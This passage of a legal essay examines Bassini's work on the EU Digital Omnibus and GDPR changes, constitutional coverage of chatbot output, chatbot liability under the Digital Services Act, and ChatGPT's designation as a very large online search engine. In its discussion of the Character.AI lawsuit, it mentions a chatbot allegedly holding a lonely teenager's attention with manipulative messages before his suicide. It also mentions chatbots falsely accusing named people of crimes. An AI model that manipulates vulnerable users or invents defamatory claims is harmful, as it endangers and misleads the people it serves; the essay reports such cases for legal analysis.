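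They also recommend that Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, assess any substantial amendment it proposes. This is probably their most useful suggestion, because legislators can change a bill so much that the original assessment no longer applies.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of two regulations that would simplify the EU's digital laws. One would amend the GDPR and several other laws, and the other would amend the AI Act. By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed on the AI Act changes but were still discussing the rest. The Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment, saying the changes were "targeted and technical". Bassini and Firullo object that some of the changes affect the foundations of data protection law, and that their likely effects are hard to judge without a full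 assessment.

The two authors start from the premise that data protection and AI innovation "are not inherently in conflict". (CERRE's web page for the report omits the "not", which reverses the meaning.) Speakers of a small European language, for example, benefit if developers can train models on enough text in that language. People's interests diverge from a company's when it uses their personal data for something they neither expect nor benefit from. The authors argue that a good rule would treat these situations differently.

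They support three changes, each with reservations. The first concerns the legal basis for training. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on certain grounds. One is consent, which a developer can hardly obtain from everyone whose data appears in web text. Another is "legitimate interest", which requires that the processing be necessary for a lawful purpose and that people's rights not outweigh that purpose. The Omnibus would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest.

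Bassini and Firullo welcome the confirmation but want the text tightened. As drafted, it would let member states require consent after all, which could produce different rules in different countries. It would also give people an unconditional right to object, which the GDPR otherwise reserves for direct marketing. In the executive summary, they say the provision would remove "significant legal uncertainty", but in the detailed discussion they conclude that it adds only marginally to legal certainty, since regulators already accept legitimate interest and developers would still have to weigh it against people's rights case by case.

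The second change would let more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in AI. The AI Act currently allows only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The authors point out that bias also occurs in other systems, and approve of the condition that the use be strictly necessary. The third change would move the rules on cookies that involve personal data from the ePrivacy Directive to the more flexible GDPR. The authors want more exemptions for low-risk uses such as fraud detection, and oppose a six-month ban on asking users for consent again after they refuse.

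Bassini and Firullo reject the Commission's new definition of personal data, under which the same information could be personal for one organisation and not for another. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and passed the records to an AI developer, the records would remain personal data for the hospital, which has the key, but might fall outside the GDPR for the developer. The Court of Justice had said something similar in 2025, but the EU's data protection authorities objected that the Commission's text went further than the judgment. Bassini and Firullo agree that a simplification package should not alter the scope of a fundamental right. They add that each company in a chain would have to work out whether it could identify anyone, and that small companies would find this hardest.

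They also criticize a plan to let people accept or refuse tracking once, through their browser, instead of on every website. Consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed, but people would choose a browser setting before learning about any particular site. The plan could also strengthen the few companies that make browsers and reduce the advertising income that pays for free content. The objection about consent is stronger, but it applies only to accepting tracking. A person can refuse all tracking without knowing the details of each site, as the authors partly acknowledge when they note that blanket refusals might be valid.

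They are less settled on the right of access, which lets people ask what data a company has about them. The Commission would let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. In their legal analysis, they call some of the criticism of this proposal overstated, because the Commission's examples concern people who use requests to extract money. In their economic analysis, they expect the change to deter journalists and campaigners while preventing little abuse that companies cannot already refuse. They ultimately ask for clearer wording that protects requests that support other fundamental rights.

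Sponsorship does not explain these positions very well. Apple and Mozilla make browsers, for instance, and the authors repeatedly warn that reforms could favour large incumbents. However, some of their evidence on compliance costs comes from a 2025 report that Firullo co-wrote for Amazon. They also cite independent research, including a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman that found about 26 per cent fewer monthly technology investment deals in the EU after the GDPR took effect. They accept that the GDPR alone cannot explain Europe's weak investment.

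González Fuster is much more critical of the Omnibus in the Rivista di diritti comparati issue that Bassini edited, calling it an attack on the right to data protection, whatever the Commission says. Legislators developed that right from the 1970s onwards because they feared what computers and automated decisions could do to individuals, so she finds it perverse to weaken it just as AI spreads. She also disputes the idea that data protection obstructs AI, since the law mostly sets conditions for using data and already allows proportionate limits.

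González Fuster and Bassini agree on more than their tone suggests, including the definition of personal data. Bassini and Firullo complain that authorities have often applied the GDPR with an "absolutist focus" on privacy, and they think carefully drafted amendments could correct this. But González Fuster thinks the Commission has already conceded too much by treating a fundamental right as an obstacle to growth. Her objection is hardest to answer where the Commission offers no evidence that a weaker right would produce more innovation. An impact assessment was the obvious place to provide that evidence, and Bassini himself criticises the lack of one.

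## The argument about AI-generated speech and who answers for it

The RetrAIn project also produced Bassini's main work on AI and free speech, *Speech without a Speaker* (2025), a 37-page article in the *European Constitutional Law Review*. In it, Bassini asks whether constitutions protect what systems like ChatGPT produce. Suppose a government bans chatbots from criticising its ministers. If chatbot output counts as speech, the government must justify the ban under the constitution's free-speech guarantee. If the output does not count as speech, users have no free-speech argument against the ban, however much information it keeps from them.

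Lawyers call this the question of constitutional coverage. It is separate from protection, which concerns whether a particular restriction is lawful. The free-speech guarantee covers a newspaper article, for example, but a court can still award damages if the article is libellous. Bassini can therefore argue for coverage of chatbot output without defending the false accusations that chatbots sometimes generate.

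### Why speech may not need a speaker

The three traditional positive reasons for protecting speech are that it helps people fulfil themselves, that democracy depends on it, and that open debate advances the search for truth. Bassini thinks that none of them rules out an AI speaker, but that they may have limited force for machine speech. It is hard to say, for instance, what self-fulfilment would mean for a language model. He relies mainly on a fourth, negative reason, distrust of government, since officials may want to suppress a criticism whether a person or a machine wrote it.

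Bassini mentions a weakness of this reason in a footnote. The American scholars Toni Massaro, Helen Norton and Margot Kaminski, on whose work he draws, concede that distrust alone offers no useful principle for deciding when a government may regulate speech. It gives judges a reason to examine a law closely, but no way to decide which laws to uphold.

Bassini then contrasts free speech with copyright, arguing that speech can exist without a human speaker. Copyright traditionally requires a human author, so a text no human wrote may have no author in law. The difference makes sense because copyright gives someone an exclusive right and so needs an owner, while a free-speech guarantee limits what the state may do.

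Bassini considers who the speaker might be. American courts grant free-speech rights to corporations, and the European Court of Human Rights grants them to media companies, so a speaker need not be an individual. The programmers might seem to be the speakers, but an AI system infers its output from data and can produce things they never intended. Bassini therefore focuses on the reader instead. He cites Kaminski's remark that when a government censors a political novel, it wrongs readers equally whether an algorithm or Tolstoy wrote the book.

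The US Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information under the First Amendment, although the text does not mention one. Bassini follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that a law against chatbot output critical of the political majority would be presumptively unconstitutional because it would discriminate by viewpoint. A university could still ban chatbots from its exams, since that rule does not depend on what the chatbot writes.

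Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights explicitly protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it, and allows restrictions that are proportionate to a legitimate aim. Bassini's best example is *Cengiz v Turkey* (2015). Turkey had blocked all of YouTube to prevent access to ten web pages, and some law professors who used the site complained. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation and accepted the professors as victims, although the order had not targeted them. The case shows that people who receive information can bring their own claims. But people had made the videos on YouTube, so the case does not establish that a machine's text is "information" under Article 10. Bassini writes only that the Court could theoretically review a limit on AI output in the same way.

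A European right to receive information might also support regulation. In 1979 the Court referred to the public's right to be "properly informed", but it dropped the word "properly" in later judgments. If the Court revived that idea, a state might have a duty to act against chatbots that mislead people. Bassini leaves this question open.

He concludes that, despite their differences, neither the First Amendment nor Article 10 gives an apparent reason to exclude AI-generated content from constitutional coverage. He adds that not every use of generative AI amounts to speech. States may still prohibit output that harms interests such as privacy or reputation, but courts should review such laws for their effect on the public's right to receive information, even if there is no speaker. This approach gives the chatbot no rights and does not require giving its developer any. The hardest cases involve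 harmful but lawful content, such as much disinformation, and he notes that this difficulty already exists elsewhere online.

### The case against protection

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, reaches a very different conclusion for the United States. He argues that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Its developers built it to produce almost anything and cannot predict its answers. Its users ask because they want something they have not already thought of. The AI has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights come from those of the people who make it up, so the company cannot claim a right that none of them has.

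Salib is concerned about safety and thinks laws will have to stop AI systems from helping people make biological weapons or attack power plants. If the output were protected speech, the government might have to show that it was intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. A regulator that found dangerous output while testing a model before release could hardly show that.

Salib accepts that people have a First Amendment interest in reading what an AI writes, so he and Bassini disagree mostly about how much that interest counts. Both cite *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The government had refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court recognised the academics' interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason. Salib would apply the same lenient test to AI output.

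Sunstein considers *Kleindienst* a special case because it concerned immigration. Salib responds that *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) was also an immigration case, yet the Court gave much stronger protection to a foreign union organiser who was already in the country. He therefore thinks the difference depended on whether the speaker had rights. He finds the same pattern in *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), where the Court let California prisons refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular inmates.

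Bassini could reply that American courts give officials unusual freedom at borders and in prisons, and that someone using a chatbot at home is in neither place. He could also point out that the law in *Kleindienst* excluded people for advocating communism. A test that allowed such a law might also allow political restrictions on chatbots, Bassini's greatest fear. Salib would require the government's reason to be genuine, but a government that wants to silence criticism can usually find a respectable reason, such as fighting disinformation.

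*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) helps Bassini more directly. The Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The senders were foreign governments whose own rights were doubtful, but the recipients won. Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. That reading is plausible, but it does not explain why the recipients' interest in the material should count for so little.

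Salib has the stronger argument on weapons. Bassini says that states may restrict AI output as they may restrict other speech, but Salib considers that standard too strict in the United States. The problem is smaller in Europe, where a proportionate law against weapons instructions would probably survive review.

An American court had a chance to decide the question in a case against Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot service Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, aged fourteen, died by suicide after months of intimate exchanges with one of its chatbots, and his mother sued. Dobson Santiago explains in *The Listener's First Amendment* that the company relied on its users' right to receive the output, much the same right on which Bassini bases his theory. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke that right, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that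 stage that the output was speech, and she let claims about the product's design proceed. Her order does not establish that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment, and no appeal court reviewed it because the parties settled in January 2026.

The company's defence also shows how a right that belongs to readers can help a business avoid liability to them. Dobson Santiago would cover the ideas a chatbot expresses but not the way a company designed it, so a claim about missing age checks could go ahead. The distinction is less clear if a company has trained a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative messages, because the defect is then what the chatbot writes. Bassini similarly remarks that not every use of AI is speech, but he offers no test for such a case.

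### Chatbots and the Digital Services Act

Even if the law treats a chatbot's answer as speech, someone may still be liable for the harm it causes. In the EU, that liability depends largely on whether the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies. The DSA, a 2022 regulation, keeps the E-Commerce Directive's liability exemption for hosts and lets users report illegal material through a "notice-and-action" procedure.

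The DSA places further duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and minors, take measures to reduce them, and undergo independent audits.

The legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila argued in 2023 that large language models could already qualify as search engines. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites in response to a query and returns information "in any format". In his 2025 article, Bassini found no solid basis for this reading, partly because legislators did not have generative AI in mind. This objection is weak because the definition leaves the format open. A better objection is that the definition also requires an "intermediary service", which normally handles other people's content.

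Bassini and Andrea Palumbo develop that objection in *Beyond Intermediaries*, published on Verfassungsblog in April 2026 after investigations into illegal content from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. A social network stores what its users post, whereas a chatbot's user supplies only a prompt and the system generates the answer. If generating the answer counts as creating content, the provider resembles a publisher and falls outside the exemption. Chatbots also don't fit the definition of an online platform well, because a platform must spread users' information to the public and a prompt normally stays private.

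Bassini and Palumbo would nevertheless apply the DSA, or a special regime based on it. They describe the arrangement as a stick and a carrot. Providers of the largest chatbots would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and in return providers would have a host's limited liability for illegal output. They also think it would be paradoxical if the Commission could examine a chatbot inside a large social network but not an equally risky standalone one.

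They see a gap in the AI Act that the DSA could fill. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to general-purpose models, but people use applications built on those models. To keep a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, for example, the model's developer can test how the model responds to prompts about self-harm and train it to refuse. But even a model that passes every test can be dangerous in an application that lacks safeguards such as a warning on the screen, a way to interrupt the conversation or contact with emergency services.

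Bassini and Palumbo say the proposed exchange would particularly benefit small and medium-sized providers below the 45 million threshold. Those providers would still have to deal with notices, but they would gain the limited liability without the systemic-risk duties that are supposed to justify it.

### A false answer about an accountant

The case of the accountant in Milan, whom a chatbot falsely describes as convicted of fraud, also shows the effect of limited liability. A potential client might read that answer and hire someone else.

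If the provider counts as a content provider, the accountant can sue it over that first answer without having complained beforehand. She must still meet the requirements of national defamation law, which may include showing that the provider was at fault. If she wins, the provider may have to compensate her for the lost client.

Under hosting rules, the provider is not liable for the first answer if it did not know about that answer. Once the accountant reports it, the provider must act quickly, perhaps by filtering the claim. If the provider does so, she receives nothing for the client she lost before she reported the answer. If the provider ignores her, it loses the exemption and she can sue under national law.

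Notice-and-action also works less well for chatbots than for social networks. The accountant can find a defamatory post at its web address, but a chatbot's answer appears in a private conversation, so she may lose clients without learning why. Even if she notifies the provider, it has no single post to delete. The chatbot may repeat the accusation to the next user in different words, and it is unclear whether her notice about the first answer gives the provider knowledge of the later one.

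The most important difference is that when a social network is exempt, she can still sue the person who wrote the post. The chatbot's user did not make the accusation and may only have asked whether she was a good accountant. If the chatbot's provider is also exempt, probably nobody compensates her for the harm done before she gave notice.

This is the main difficulty in Bassini's position. He has two good arguments for limited liability, both familiar from the law on hosts. The first is that nobody at the provider reads an answer before it appears. The second is that a provider that risks damages for every error may make its chatbot refuse questions about named people, including questions about a politician's misconduct that it could have answered accurately. The second argument fits his concern for the right to receive information.

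His theory of coverage does not contradict limited liability either, because it rests on the reader's rights and does not require the provider to claim the output as its own speech. But a host's exemption assumes that the content came from someone else. Bassini concedes that large language models do more than select third-party material, and that their output is more like the models' own product. Providers choose the training data, adjust the model and set its filters, so they have more influence over the output than a host has over its users' posts.

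Bassini and Palumbo present limited liability as a way to avoid strict liability, under which a provider is liable even if it was careful, but those are not the only options. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. According to Dobson Santiago, the court in Georgia applied ordinary defamation law and ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters could not show that the company was at fault. American law is unusually favourable to defendants in such cases, so a European court might have decided differently. The case still shows that a chatbot provider can defend itself without the exemption for hosting providers.

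A full exemption is therefore hard to justify as an interpretation of the current DSA. It is easier to defend as a compromise that legislators could adopt openly through the special regime that Bassini and Palumbo mention. Such a regime could keep notice-and-action but make careless providers liable for harm that occurred before the notice.

### ChatGPT as a very large online search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, adopting the reading that Bassini had doubted. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service under the DSA's strictest rules. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to queries by searching the web. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT,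 Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Fines can reach 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 31 March 2026, according to the news site Creatives Unite. That is more than three times the threshold and about a third more than the 120.4 million reported earlier in Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*. Neither figure includes ChatGPT users who never search the web with it.

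It is less clear how far the designation covers those conversations. For example, Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that a request for a list of election candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that such a conversation could be covered, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and the chat function may be one. The German researcher Tobias Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the classification defensible but thinks its consequences depend on how the Commission applies it.

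In *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Bassini calls the decision an important step and accepts that a search engine may return a summary instead of links. But he doubts that a service that generates an answer is acting as a neutral intermediary, and he finds it hard to draw the line between compiling other people's content and editing it. He also asks how the rule that very large services must offer at least one recommendation option not based on profiling would work. The rule could affect a chatbot that adapts its answers to a user's earlier conversations, if those answers count as recommendations.

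Bassini most welcomes the Commission's new power to demand safeguards in the application itself, including emergency measures for users at immediate risk. That would address the gap he and Palumbo had described. But someone in distress is more likely to confide in the chatbot than to search the web with it. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether the designation covers ordinary conversations, a question Bassini raises but does not answer.

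The designation does not settle the liability question either. Stan argues that classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI a host's exemption and implied that the model's output was third-party material. That label would have helped OpenAI's case, but the exemption covers only information that users provide, so a court could still have refused to apply it to generated answers. The position of search engines is even less certain, because the DSA exempts services that transmit, cache or host information and does not specify which of these a search engine does. OpenAI therefore has the risk duties that Bassini wanted, but no assurance of the limited liability he would have given in return. It may have to reduce the number of false accusations ChatGPT produces, but the accountant in Milan still cannot know whether she could recover damages for the one made against her.
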